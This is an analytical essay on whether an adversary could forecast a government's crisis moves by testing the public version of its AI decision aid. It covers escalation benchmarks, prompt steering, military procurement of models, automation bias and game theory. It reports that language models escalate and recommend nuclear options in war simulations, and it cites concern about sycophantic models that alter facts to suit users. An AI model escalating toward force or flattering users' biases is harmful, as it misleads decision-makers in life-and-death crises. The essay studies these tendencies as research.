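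The country the model was advising made the largest difference. Averaged over the eight models, nuclear options made up 31 per cent of responses for North Korea, 20 per cent for Pakistan, 17 per cent each for Russia and France, and 10 per cent for the United States. GLM's rate was 12.6 per cent for the United States and 55 per cent for North Korea. Claude was the exception, with its highest rates for Pakistan and France.

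These differences aren't necessarily errors. Pakistan does threaten early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack, and a good adviser would take that into account. In a smaller check on the benchmark, a quarter of the responses that cast China as the decision-maker mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. A should name the real countries in its questions, because a country's identity can triple the rate and a question about "State B" leaves it out.

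A also cannot assume that a ranking of countries from one set of questions will hold for another. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, tested seven earlier models on 400 scenarios about escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. Those models were most aggressive when they advised the United States or Britain, but in the nuclear benchmark the United States had the lowest rate. The two benchmarks used different models, scenarios and options, so it is unclear which difference reversed the order. The models may treat the United States as a country with strong conventional forces, which it would use before making any nuclear threat.

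To test the effect of pressure, Jensen and colleagues added two sentences to the escalation scenarios. One said that the situation threatened the country's survival, and the other that some people were arguing for a strategic nuclear strike. Adding them raised the nuclear-option rate by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT and 4.1 for GLM. The changes for the other five models were too small to distinguish from chance. A version that mentioned a smaller, tactical strike had a clear effect only on DeepSeek.

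These effects are smaller than the 21-point gap between North Korea and the United States, but DeepSeek started from a rate of 15.8 per cent, so a rise of 8.3 points is an increase of about half. The sentences were added only to the scenario, and every model kept the same standing instructions throughout, so the benchmark can't show what would happen if B's staff rewrote those instructions.

A model's advice on one subject is also a poor guide to its advice on another, so A has to ask about blockades to learn what the model advises about them. GLM and DeepSeek gave the most similar answers on escalation but were far apart on arms control. Claude was among the least forceful models in a crisis, yet it declined arms control agreements more often than five of the other seven. All the models advised against building nuclear weapons in 99 to 100 per cent of responses.

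A list of options can also hide the advice that a model would give without one. When Jensen and colleagues reran 17 scenarios and added "None of the above", the models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation responses and 14 of 24 arms control responses. Most of the alternatives they proposed combined listed options or attached conditions to them, and all 14 on arms control offered to cooperate if the other side met certain terms. The exercise might be useful to A only if it shows whether the model advises "send escorts" or "send escorts unless the food ships pass by Friday".

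The benchmark has no human answers to compare with the models' answers. Experts might also disagree with each other, or change their own answers a week later, but nobody has yet tested this by asking a group of officials about the same 76 crises five times.

### Longer crises and open questions

Two studies from 2024 started this line of research, with models that are now obsolete. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) simulated eight invented countries dealing with each other over 14 days. In each simulation, one language model played all eight countries. Every day each country could take up to three of 27 actions, from trade talks to a nuclear attack, and send messages to the others. A separate model then described the consequences to all the countries before the next day. Some simulations began with an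 invasion or a cyberattack, and others with no crisis.

All five models that Rivera and colleagues tested escalated to some degree, often suddenly and unpredictably. Arms races were common, and in rare cases a country used nuclear weapons. The researchers cautioned that the details of their prompts had probably affected the results.

The sudden jumps are less surprising given the length of the game. Suppose A can predict a model's choice on any given day with 80 per cent accuracy, about the level in the nuclear benchmark. If the errors are independent, the chance of predicting all 14 days correctly is 0.8¹⁴, or about 4 per cent. In practice, if A predicts one day wrongly, it will also be wrong about the situation the model faces the next day. A may still be able to estimate how often such games end badly, but it would have to run many complete games and play B's opponent realistically in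 each one. A can forecast B's first response to the blockade much more reliably than B's behaviour in the third week.

In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) asked five models for advice on an American confrontation with China in the Taiwan Strait. The models answered in their own words, because officers seldom choose from a numbered list. The researchers collected 20 answers to the same prompt from each model, repeated this 20 times, and used software to score how far each pair of answers differed in meaning, from 0 for identical texts to near 1 for unrelated ones. In their trials, swapping in synonyms gave an average score of 0.08, rearranging sentences gave 0.17, and changing the meaning gave 0.37. They treated scores of 0.25 or more as a sign of some real difference. All five models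 scored well above the levels for rewording alone.

An inconsistency score like this can exaggerate how hard it is for A to predict the advice B will get. One pair of answers from GPT-4 scored 0.73, among the most inconsistent results. One answer recommended talks through the United Nations, withdrawing a damaged destroyer and sending no more troops for now. The other recommended a closed session of the Security Council, a hotline, $200 million for automated ship defences and permission to use flares and sound cannon against militia boats. B's navy would notice the difference, but the answers agree on what may matter most to A, since neither recommends opening fire.

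The models gave more consistent advice after an American ship misfired and killed Chinese personnel. Shrivastava and colleagues suggest that a specific incident leaves fewer sensible responses than a general build-up of tension. If that holds more widely, A would find it easier to forecast the advice on a single provocation than on the crisis as a whole.

Shrivastava and colleagues also separated the effect of rewording from that of random sampling, which is controlled by a setting called temperature. At zero the model always takes the most likely token, and the usual default is 1. With the temperature at zero, they gave four OpenAI models 20 versions of the Taiwan prompt with the same meaning. The answers still varied about as much as when the models answered a single wording repeatedly at a temperature of 0.2, which is well below the variation at the default setting. When the researchers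 changed the crisis, the deciding country or the role the model played, the answers varied much more, about as much as at a temperature of 0.6 to 0.8 for most of the models. Some of that variation is appropriate, since different crises can call for different advice.

So B can't make its aid fully predictable or fully reliable by turning the temperature down, because its officers will still phrase the question in their own way and may work in another language. Jensen and colleagues, who used only English, cite a finding by the researcher R. Touchent that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese.

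### Changing the instructions

In July 2025, Elbaum and Panter, two researchers connected with the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, tested how easily users could make such a model escalate less. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* rebuilt the game of Rivera and colleagues with a small open-weight model, Mistral-7B, and started it without a crisis. Each action in the game has a score, from −2 for steps such as peace talks to 60 for a nuclear attack. With the ordinary prompt and a temperature of 1, the average score per country was 6.37.

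| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.37 | – |
| Temperature of 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature of 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Instruction to weigh goals against the risk of a bad reaction | 4.61 | 28% |
| Instruction to think about de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

The most effective change added fewer than 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800. The added words were instructions to write down private thoughts about ways to de-escalate before choosing actions. Nuclear attacks were already rare, and with this change there were none. Adding a 50-word summary of research on escalation had a much smaller effect, a reduction of about 8 per cent.

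Elbaum and Panter conclude that alarm about escalating models is premature, but one small model and ten games for each change are thin evidence for that. Their result is most worrying for A, because someone on B's staff could add a sentence that halves the aid's tendency to escalate, and A would see no sign of it when questioning the public model. The successful changes also narrowed the spread of scores. Totals per country ranged from about 1 to 12 at a temperature of 1, and from about 1 to 5 at 0.01. A careful B might therefore end up with a calmer aid, but it would be easier to forecast only for an adversary who knew about the changes.

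This effect is far larger than the effect of the pressure sentences in the nuclear benchmark, and differences in study design may explain much of the gap. Jensen and colleagues added facts and opinions to a scenario and asked one question. Elbaum and Panter told the model what to think about and repeated the instruction every day for 14 days, so each calmer choice led to a calmer situation the next day. Their model, a small one from 2024, may also have been easier to steer.

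### Why do models escalate?

Debate over the causes revived after Payne's *Shall we play a game?* (2026) reported sobering results from simulated nuclear crises between leading models. Panda and Reddie's *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (2026) offers the models' training text as a plausible cause. The classic works of nuclear strategy, including Schelling's, are mostly about threats and resolve, and much less has been published on how to end a nuclear war early or accept defeat. Governments also publicly exaggerate their readiness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on adversaries believing in it, while officials keep their doubts for closed meetings that are absent from the training text. Panda and Reddie acknowledge that nobody can see how a model weighs its sources.

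League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, suspect that models escalate because of how the games are designed. Both work at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. They set up a border crisis between two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, and let the models playing them choose their own aims. There were some nuclear demonstrations but no war. They then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the models again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. Finally, they gave Red an explicit objective, to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the game turned nuclear.

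League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. Their games also differed from Payne's in that the models began without set goals and could write any move instead of choosing from a menu. They say they don't know which of these differences mattered. They propose fixing one model version and one scenario, then varying the goals and the form of the moves over a few hundred runs. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, would go further and bar such games from informing policy without an auditable safety case.

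The earlier results fit both explanations in part. Rivera and colleagues gave their simulated countries goals and made some of them hostile to the existing order, so League and Dawson would expect escalation even in a game that started without a crisis. The models in the nuclear benchmark often threatened nuclear force but almost never used it, which is roughly how nuclear states behave in public and so fits Panda and Reddie's explanation. But training text can't be the only cause. If it were, models trained on much the same text should give much the same advice, yet 27 of the 28 possible pairs of models in the benchmark differed on escalation by more than chance. In the 2024 games, GPT-4-Base escalated more than the other four models, and it was the only one that hadn't gone through the later stage of training, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer rewards the ones they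 prefer. That suggests the later stage has a large effect of its own.

League and Dawson also describe a kind of consistency that should worry B. In a set of Napoleonic wargames, the model playing France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier in the game. It seems to have been repeating history instead of responding to the situation. Blockades also have famous precedents, such as the Soviet blockade of Berlin in 1948, which the Western powers answered with an airlift. If B's model bases its advice on Berlin whenever it is asked about a blockade, A could predict that advice from the historical record, and B would be getting advice suited to Berlin instead of its own crisis.

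### Forecasting without the opponent's prompt

The dispute matters to A because A doesn't know what instructions B's staff have given their aid. If Panda and Reddie are right, the tendency to escalate comes from text that both the public model and B's aid were trained on. It should show up under many different instructions, so A can learn something useful even if its prompt differs from B's. B could still weaken the tendency by tuning its aid on other material, but it would first have to know about it.

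If League and Dawson are right, a single line about B's objective in the aid's instructions could matter more than everything A has measured. Suppose B's staff have told the aid either to keep the island's trade open or to put avoiding war ahead of almost everything else. The public model recommends opening fire in 40 per cent of its answers when given the trade instruction and in 2 per cent when given the one about avoiding war. If A thinks the two instructions are equally likely, it will forecast 21 per cent. That forecast is wrong whichever instruction B's staff wrote, and running the model more times won't correct it.

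A can find out how serious this problem is by running League and Dawson's proposed experiment on the public model, with its own guesses at B's instructions. League and Dawson expect that knowing which models an adversary uses, and for which problems, may help to predict its decisions. The objective may be the easiest part of B's prompt to guess, because B has publicly promised to protect the island and B's staff would have little reason to keep that from their own aid. A 50-word instruction to think about de-escalation is much harder to guess, because no minister would announce it.

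If the model's answers depend heavily on its instructions, A needs a spy or a leak to reveal B's instructions more than it needs to ask the model further questions. But if the model recommends escorts in nine answers out of ten under every set of instructions that A can think of, A has little need to know which set B's staff wrote.

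## Does predicting the model mean predicting the government?

A's analysts can estimate what the public model would advise about the blockade, but A's government needs to know what B's navy will do. That depends on B's fielded aid, the advice it gives B's staff, the decision B's leader makes and the orders the ships carry out. A forecast based on the public model can go wrong at any of these points.

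### Which models governments use

The Pentagon, which now calls itself the War Department, has named eight companies that will put AI on its classified networks, partly to "augment warfighter decision-making". They are SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. According to Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*, the announcement came in May 2026, and Claude had reached classified systems earlier through a pilot programme.

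This list doesn't show which model a particular headquarters uses, and that can change within months. In September 2026 the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said that about 90 per cent of classified work had moved off Anthropic's models and that the Maven work had moved "months ago", according to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. Maven's users had since tried newer versions of ChatGPT and Grok. Maven had therefore already dropped Claude when Iran publicly named it in November. Michael also said that relying on a single model had been a mistake. With several in use, an adversary has to guess which one the relevant staff will ask.

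China publishes no such list, but its military posts notices of what it wants to buy. In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick analysed thousands of AI-related notices from three years and found requests for models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and iFlytek. In August 2025 one unit wanted a DeepSeek system that could translate, answer questions and analyse flight paths. Another request was for DeepSeek to help command a group of unmanned vehicles. In *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, Cheung and Lau (2025) found dozens of documents in six months requesting DeepSeek-based tools. The platform they searched posts about 25,000 notices a day.

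A joint report by two congressional committees, published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), cites some notices that are more closely related to command decisions. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes one from January 2026 for servers to support an "intelligent command information system", on which developers would work with both DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen. Another, from May, required four model families (DeepSeek, Qwen, Moonshot's Kimi and MiniMax's models) to run on an internal military network without internet access.

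A procurement notice shows what a unit wanted, which may differ from what it received and what its officers now use. McFaul and Bresnick say they can't make comprehensive claims about the Chinese military's adoption of AI. Reuters, in a report carried by the Taipei Times (2025), could not verify all the tenders behind Cheung and Lau's work. None of the notices described in these accounts is for a system to advise leaders on whether to escalate.

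Still, the notices suggest that American analysts can study the other side's models more privately than Chinese analysts can. Developers have released the weights of many models in the four families, so an American analyst can run them in private, while a Chinese analyst has to query ChatGPT or Grok through an interface that the provider monitors. The isolated network may even help the American. A model without internet access can't depend on its developer's servers, so the military must hold its own copy, and that copy may have started as a file anyone can download. Cheung and Lau report that some Chinese analysts fear this openness could expose code and let an adversary manipulate the systems.

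China shares some of the advantage. DW describes Reflection, one of the Pentagon's eight suppliers, as a maker of open-source AI. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), Chinese military researchers have also trained domestic systems on the outputs of OpenAI and Anthropic models, so some Chinese systems may partly imitate those American models.

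### How the fielded aid differs from the public model

An adversary that downloads the right public model may still not have the version a government uses. IANS reports that a Chinese notice in October 2024 asked for Zhipu's GLM models on a military office network where they could be adapted for local use. Once staff have adapted a model, the public file is only its starting point. American military versions also differ from the public ones, though it is hard to tell by how much. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, reports that the Pentagon says ChatGPT Mil offers "a familiar commercial experience" but is "tailored to warfighter needs". That could mean a retrained model or just different menus.

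If a developer has retrained the model, the change could matter most for advice about force. The Pentagon wanted AI for "all lawful purposes", without Anthropic's restrictions on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the two fell out over this. Suppose B has made the same demand and its supplier has tuned the aid to discuss strikes that the public version declines to recommend. A would then underestimate how often the aid advises opening fire, which is the mistake most likely to result in A losing ships.

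B's private instructions can also change the advice without any retraining, as Elbaum and Panter's short de-escalation prompt did.

Secret data would be a problem for A even if it had a perfect copy of B's aid. Suppose B has intercepted a message in which A's admiral admits that his ships can stay on station for only ten days. With this message, B's aid advises waiting. The public model, told only that the ships have arrived, advises escorts. A knows about the ten-day limit but doesn't know that B knows. A can ask the public model both versions of the question and learn that the answer depends on the limit, so A knows to keep it secret. But A still can't tell which version B's officers will ask.

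No published study seems to measure how often a military version of a model and its public relative give the same advice. At best, A could expect them to agree about four-fifths of the time, which is how often models in the nuclear benchmark matched their own most common answers. Those models had five options, and agreement would be higher with two. Any tuning, private instructions or secret data would probably make the military and public versions agree less often.

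### What reaches the leader

B's leader may never see the aid's answer in its original form. One American official told Vincent that he does not let his team bring him a product until they have run it through AI at least once. In an office like that, a language model can influence a briefing even if the person reading it never uses one. Several people may rewrite the briefing before it reaches a minister, who may not know which sentences came from a machine.

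The advice may also depend on who asks for it. *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield* (Liu, 2026) reports that the Chinese military's newspaper has called for action against the "severe threat" of models that alter facts to suit a user's biases. Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* cites Princeton research in which a popular chatbot made people more confident without bringing them closer to the truth. If B's aid behaves this way, an admiral who wants to fight and a diplomat who wants to talk could each get advice that supports their own view. A can imitate both of them when it questions the public model, but it needs ordinary intelligence work to learn which one the leader listens to.

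Even the developer may not know how a government uses its model. Defense One reports that Anthropic officials learned only afterwards that their tools had helped plan the American raid into Venezuela on January 3, 2026. An adversary will usually know less than the developer.

### Do people follow the advice?

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested how readily people change their minds on a machine's advice, using 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants judged from the shape of the wings and tail whether pictured aircraft were friendly or hostile. They had five practice rounds with feedback, then ten real rounds with part of the aircraft hidden and a time limit of 7 or 10 seconds. After most first answers, an adviser recommended an identification, and participants could keep or change their answer. The adviser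 was either an AI or a human analyst, described as either thoroughly tested or still in testing, and its advice was right or wrong at random.

Participants changed their answers 23 per cent of the time. When the adviser was an AI, the estimated rate was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those with somewhat more and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think this is because novices distrust the AI, while people who know a little overestimate how well they understand it.

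In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 US Army cadets at West Point (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The paper reports two sets of switching rates, 14 per cent for cadets against 23 per cent for the comparison group, and 6.5 against 11.6 per cent. In both sets, the cadets changed their answers a little more than half as often. In the lower set, they also responded to the adviser's record, switching 8.5 per cent of the time for a well-tested adviser and 4.6 per cent for one still in testing, while the comparison group hardly distinguished between the two.

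In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against a guide, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and the public in 9.0 per cent. Both groups also rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which Kahn and colleagues call algorithm aversion. They conclude that military education seems to reduce automation bias but not algorithm aversion.

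The aversion figure is probably too high. Kahn and colleagues say they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. Because the advice was random, it should have contradicted about half of those answers. But 236 cadets had five easy rounds each and received AI advice in about 44 per cent of them, which makes about 519 trials. The analysis contains 516, so it seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with a correct first answer. A cadet who kept that answer wasn't rejecting the AI's advice.

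To forecast a decision, A needs to know how often the final answer agrees with the advice, whatever the reason. Random advice agrees with half of all first answers by chance. If everyone who switched moved towards the advice, the cadets ended up agreeing with it about 64 per cent of the time and the comparable public about 73 per cent. With the lower switching rates, the figures are 57 and 62 per cent. Most of this agreement is coincidence, but it still adds to the accuracy of A's forecast.

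Neither experiment tested a head of government, or anyone in a real crisis. Horowitz and Kahn chose a task for fairly junior personnel, not "elites working in the White House". A president can't check whether A's navy will back down the way a cadet can check a wing against a picture. That might make a president rely on the aid more, since people in the nine-country study switched slightly more often in the harder rounds. But a president also has days instead of seconds to decide, many advisers and strong opinions of their own.

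Kahn and colleagues also mention a case in which people overrode the machine. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. The ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. If Iran had had a perfect copy of the system, Iran would have predicted that the airliner was safe.

How much leaders defer to AI may also change over time. China's military has long promised in its newspaper that AI will not replace commanders, but *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* (Lim, 2026) argues that the military may no longer be able to keep that promise. A has to study a particular leader to learn how much that leader defers, because it cannot learn this by questioning any model.

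### How the errors combine

Suppose B's leader has two options, to wait or to send escorts. The public model recommends the same option as B's fielded aid 80 per cent of the time, the leader follows the aid 70 per cent of the time, and the two rates are independent. A predicts that B will do whatever the public model recommends. The prediction is right if the models match and the leader follows the aid. It is also right if the models differ and the leader rejects the aid, because with only two options the two errors cancel out:

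0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62

So the forecast is right 62 per cent of the time, and it improves as the leader defers more:

| Leader follows the aid | A's forecast is right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 56% |
| 70% | 62% |
| 80% | 68% |
| 90% | 74% |
| 100% | 80% |

Each 10-point increase in deference makes A's forecast 6 points more accurate. If B's leader agrees with the aid only half the time, the forecast is no better than a coin toss, even if A has stolen the aid itself. A therefore benefits from B's automation bias and would want B's leader to trust the aid.

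Other complications lower the figure. If B's ships do what the leader decided only 90 per cent of the time, and the opposite otherwise, accuracy falls from 62 to just under 60 per cent. If the leader has a third option, such as opening fire, two errors no longer always cancel out. With errors spread evenly over the other options, the forecast of the leader's decision is right 59 per cent of the time, though a blind guess would then be right only a third of the time.

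The rates are unlikely to be independent in practice. Suppose half of all crises are clear-cut, and in these the two models always agree and the leader follows the aid 90 per cent of the time. In the other, more difficult half, the models agree 60 per cent of the time and the leader follows the aid 50 per cent of the time. The averages are still 80 and 70 per cent, but A's forecast is now right 70 per cent of the time overall and 50 per cent of the time in the difficult crises. All of the improvement comes from the clear-cut crises, where A might have guessed the outcome without a model.

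A also has to ask how well it could do without the model. If B has waited in three out of four comparable crises, A would be right 75 per cent of the time by always predicting that B will wait, which beats 62 per cent. The model can still add something to the historical record. Suppose its recommendation matches B's decision 62 per cent of the time, whichever way B decides, and this time it recommends escorts. The chance that B sends escorts then rises from 25 per cent to:

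(0.25 × 0.62) ÷ (0.25 × 0.62 + 0.75 × 0.38) = 0.35

B will still probably wait. But if escorts would be very bad for A, a rise in their likelihood from 25 to 35 per cent could change A's plan. The stakes determine how accurate a forecast must be to matter. The same is true in the game of Chicken, where two drivers race towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve.

### The tariff formula of April 2025

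In April 2025 members of the public tried to work along this chain in the opposite direction, from a government's decision back to a chatbot. On April 2, President Trump announced "reciprocal" tariffs on most of the world. The American journalist James Surowiecki soon noticed that the rates seemed to come from just two numbers for each country, the American trade deficit in goods with it and American imports from it. The formula that the government published had two more terms, but their values were 4 and 0.25, which multiply to 1 and drop out. What remained, once the government had halved the result, was:

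tariff = ½ × (imports − exports) ÷ imports

No country's tariff rate could be lower than 10 per cent. In 2024 the United States imported about $439 billion of goods from China and had a deficit of about $295 billion, or 67 per cent of imports. Half of 67 per cent, rounded up, is the 34 per cent tariff that Trump announced.

People then asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok for an easy way to set tariffs that would even out America's trade deficits. All four suggested some version of dividing the deficit by imports, and many people concluded that a chatbot had designed the policy.

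The match is weak evidence that officials took their formula from a chatbot, because the question nearly determines the answer. Anyone who wants a simple tariff that grows with the deficit is likely to think of dividing the deficit by imports, with or without a chatbot. Suppose someone initially thought there was a 20 per cent chance that officials had used a chatbot's formula, and that a match was 90 per cent likely if they had and 60 per cent likely if they hadn't. Seeing the match should raise that 20 per cent to only about 27 per cent. Even that overstates the evidence, because people wrote their questions after seeing the formula and could reword them until a chatbot produced it.

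The formula and the chatbots' answers could also share a source. The Washington Post reported that Trump picked the formula himself over more elaborate options from his officials, and that it resembled a method his trade adviser Peter Navarro had published during Trump's first term. Chatbots are trained on public writing about trade, which includes arguments like Navarro's.

An adversary wouldn't need to know where the formula came from. If officials and chatbots tend to choose the same simple answer, a model can help to predict a government that never consults it. The 62 per cent calculation leaves out this possibility. But to ask a chatbot the right question in March 2025, a forecaster would have had to foresee that the administration would want one easy formula aimed at each country's deficit. That was the hard part, and the people who questioned the chatbots in April already knew it.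 Even the right formula would soon have misled a forecaster, because on April 9, hours after the higher rates took effect, Trump suspended most of them for 90 days and raised the rate on China.

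## When does being predictable strengthen deterrence?

B can benefit when A forecasts its behaviour well. Deterrence works only if A expects a response, and a forecast can create that expectation. If the public model recommends escorts nine times in ten once food shipments stop, A may decide to let the food ships through. B would then have protected part of the island's trade without sending a ship or making a public statement.

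### Leaving the next move to the adversary

Schelling thought a government should often want the other side to see its response as inevitable. He borrowed the idea of the "last clear chance" from accident law, where it describes the period, common before a collision, when only one driver can still prevent it. When neither side wants a fight, the advantage often goes to the side that has left this last chance to the other. The Greek commander Xenophon, expecting an attack, placed his men with their backs to an impassable ravine. They could not retreat, so the enemy had to choose between fighting and leaving. When Xenophon had to attack a hill, he left the defenders a way out.

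The American garrison in West Berlin worked in a similar way. About 7,000 troops could not have stopped the Soviet army, but their deaths would have made it very hard for Washington to stay out of the war. The troops also guarded a precise boundary, while the Western commitment to Berlin as a whole was vaguer. When the Wall went up in 1961, the Western powers decided that their obligations did not require them to knock it down. Schelling concludes that an adversary who sees a loophole in a commitment will expect the side that made the commitment to use it. If B's aid recommends escorts under every description of a food blockade, A has one fewer loophole to hope for.

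Even a response that is certain to come can fail to deter if it is weak. In *The Truth About Tripwires*, Reiter and Poast (2021) dispute the claim that small "tripwire" forces like the Berlin garrison deter aggression. *Tripped Up About Tripwires*, a War on the Rocks podcast with the two political scientists, presents their argument as a direct challenge to Schelling. A tripwire force is by definition too small to change the local balance. A could be sure that B will send escorts and still go ahead because it expects to sink them.

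Schelling also called the American commitment to other countries "not so much a policy as a prediction", because no government can decide in advance what it would do in every contingency. In May 1950, a month before the Korean War, an outsider could only estimate what the president would do if the North invaded the South. The estimate would have depended on conditions in Korea, who was advising him and what else was happening in the world. Whoever approved the invasion apparently guessed wrong. A few months later the Americans misread China's warnings and advanced towards its border, and China entered the war. Better forecasts might have spared both sides heavy losses. An AI decision aid is another source of advice that an outsider must consider when predicting a leader's decision, and the outsider can test a similar model.

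### Chicken and the paradox of omniscience

The game of Chicken is the standard model of a standoff in which each side wants the other to back down. In the blockade, A stands firm by keeping its ships in place, and B by sending escorts through. In the outcomes below, 4 is best and 1 is worst, with B's ranking first.

| | A gives way | A stands firm |
|---|---|---|
| B gives way | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| B stands firm | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

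Suppose A can forecast B's choice perfectly, and B knows it. If B is going to stand firm, A will give way, because A gets 2 by giving way and 1 by standing firm. If B is going to give way, A will stand firm and get 4. B therefore gets 4 by standing firm and 2 by giving way, so it stands firm, and A gets only 2 despite its perfect forecast.

In *The Paradox of Omniscience and the Theory of Moves* (1983), the political scientist Brams shows that an all-knowing being can do worse than its human opponent in a game, which he calls the paradox of omniscience. Of the 78 basic games in which two players have two options each, he found the paradox in six, including Chicken.

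Being able to forecast B's choice hurts A because it gives B the advantage of moving first. In Chicken, a driver can win by throwing the steering wheel out of the window where the other driver can see it. B gets the same advantage from A's forecast without throwing out the wheel. If A couldn't forecast B's choice, it might stand firm and leave B to worry.

The paradox also depends on B knowing that A can predict its moves. If A's analysts query the public model in secret, B has no reason to count on A giving way. B may then back down out of caution, and A's forecast will not have put A at a disadvantage.

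Brams proposed escaping the paradox by letting the players take turns changing their choices after the first move. If both look far enough ahead, the compromise worth 3 to each can hold. Jordan (2023), in *Game theory and omniscience*, objects that the paradox has no resolution in "normal" games, the standard kind in which each player chooses once. In his view, omniscience helps in some games and hurts in others. Which view fits a crisis depends on whether the players can take their moves back. Brams's version fits most of a blockade, which can last for weeks and lets either side reposition its ships, but Jordan's objection applies when someone has to decide whether to fire.

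### How accurate the forecast has to be

Brams and Kilgour (2017), in *Stabilizing Unstable Outcomes in Prediction Games*, analyze games in which one player imperfectly predicts the other's choice. The predictor is right with probability p, greater than one half, and always makes its best reply to its forecast. The predictee knows p but not the forecast.

Call the predictee's two options 1 and 2. If it picks option 1, it gets a₁₁ when the predictor has forecast correctly and a₁₂ when the predictor has wrongly prepared for option 2. If it picks option 2, it gets a₂₂ when the forecast is right and a₂₁ when it is wrong. On average the options are worth:

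Option 1: p·a₁₁ + (1 − p)·a₁₂

Option 2: p·a₂₂ + (1 − p)·a₂₁

Setting the two equal and solving for p gives a threshold:

p = (a₂₁ − a₁₂) ÷ [(a₂₁ − a₁₂) + (a₁₁ − a₂₂)]

As long as both differences in round brackets are positive, option 1 is better above the threshold and option 2 is better below it.

In Chicken, let B's option 1 be standing firm, and treat the rankings as if they measured how much B values each outcome. Standing firm is worth 4p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + 3p. Giving way is worth 2p + 3(1 − p), or 3 − p. The two are equal when p is 0.5, so B should stand firm if p is higher than that, meaning that A's forecasts are better than a coin toss.

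That result depends on a collision being only slightly worse than giving way. If a collision is worth c instead of 1, the threshold becomes (3 − c) ÷ (5 − c), and it rises quickly as c falls:

| Value of a collision to B | Standing firm pays if A's forecast is right more than |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% of the time |
| −10 | 87% of the time |
| −100 | 98% of the time |
| −1,000 | 99.8% of the time |

If B stands firm, it collides with A whenever A's forecast is wrong. When a collision is worth −100, standing firm benefits B only if no more than about two in a hundred of A's forecasts are wrong. A value of −100 may still understate how bad a nuclear war would be. At that value, the drop from giving way to war is 51 times as large as the drop from winning to giving way, and many governments would put the ratio far higher.

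Being predictable helps a B that stands firm in a minor clash even if A forecasts poorly, but when war would be a catastrophe, it helps only if A forecasts extremely well. At the 62 per cent accuracy of the earlier example, standing firm is worthwhile only if the payoff from a collision is above about −0.3, which might describe two coastguard ships scraping hulls.

In the model, a modest improvement in A's forecasting could cause a war that worse forecasting would have avoided. Suppose a collision has a payoff of −10. While A's forecasts are right less than 87 per cent of the time, B gives way and nobody collides. Just above 87 per cent, B starts to stand firm, and about 13 per cent of crises end in a collision. The risk then falls as A's forecasts approach perfection.

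But the model also assumes that A acts on every forecast, however unreliable. Suppose A values the outcomes as B does, with a collision at −100, and forecasts that B will give way. By standing firm, A gains 1 point if the forecast is right (4 instead of 3) and loses 102 if it is wrong (−100 instead of 2), so it should stand firm only if it is more than 99 per cent sure. A cautious A with a mediocre forecast would ignore it and give way, and B would then get 4 for standing firm and 3 for giving way. The thresholds in the table are therefore too strict for a cautious adversary. They apply to one that trusts its forecasts too much, which is a real possibility, since A's analysts may be as prone to automation bias as B's officers.

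### When a forecast keeps the peace

In Chicken, the two sides reach the compromise worth 3 to each only when B gives way and A has wrongly forecast that B would stand firm. Brams and Kilgour therefore leave Chicken off their list of eight games in which good forecasting produces cooperation. In five of the eight, no pair of choices is stable, because one side or the other always wants to switch. The other three have a stable pair, but both sides would prefer a different outcome.

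They use one of those three to model Iran and Israel before the nuclear agreement of July 2015. Iran's ranking comes first, and Israel is the predictor:

| | Israel holds back | Israel attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Iran does not build a weapon | 3, 4 | 1, 2 |
| Iran builds a weapon | 4, 1 | 2, 3 |

Without forecasts, Iran does better by building whether Israel attacks (2 rather than 1) or holds back (4 rather than 3). Israel can work this out, so it attacks, and Iran ends up with 2 and Israel with 3. Both would prefer the top-left outcome, in which Iran doesn't build and Israel doesn't attack.

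If Israel forecasts Iran's choice with accuracy p, not building is worth 3p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + 2p, to Iran, and building is worth 2p + 4(1 − p), or 4 − 2p. Iran therefore does better by not building if Israel is right more than 75 per cent of the time. At 90 per cent, for example, not building is worth 2.8 and building is worth 2.2.

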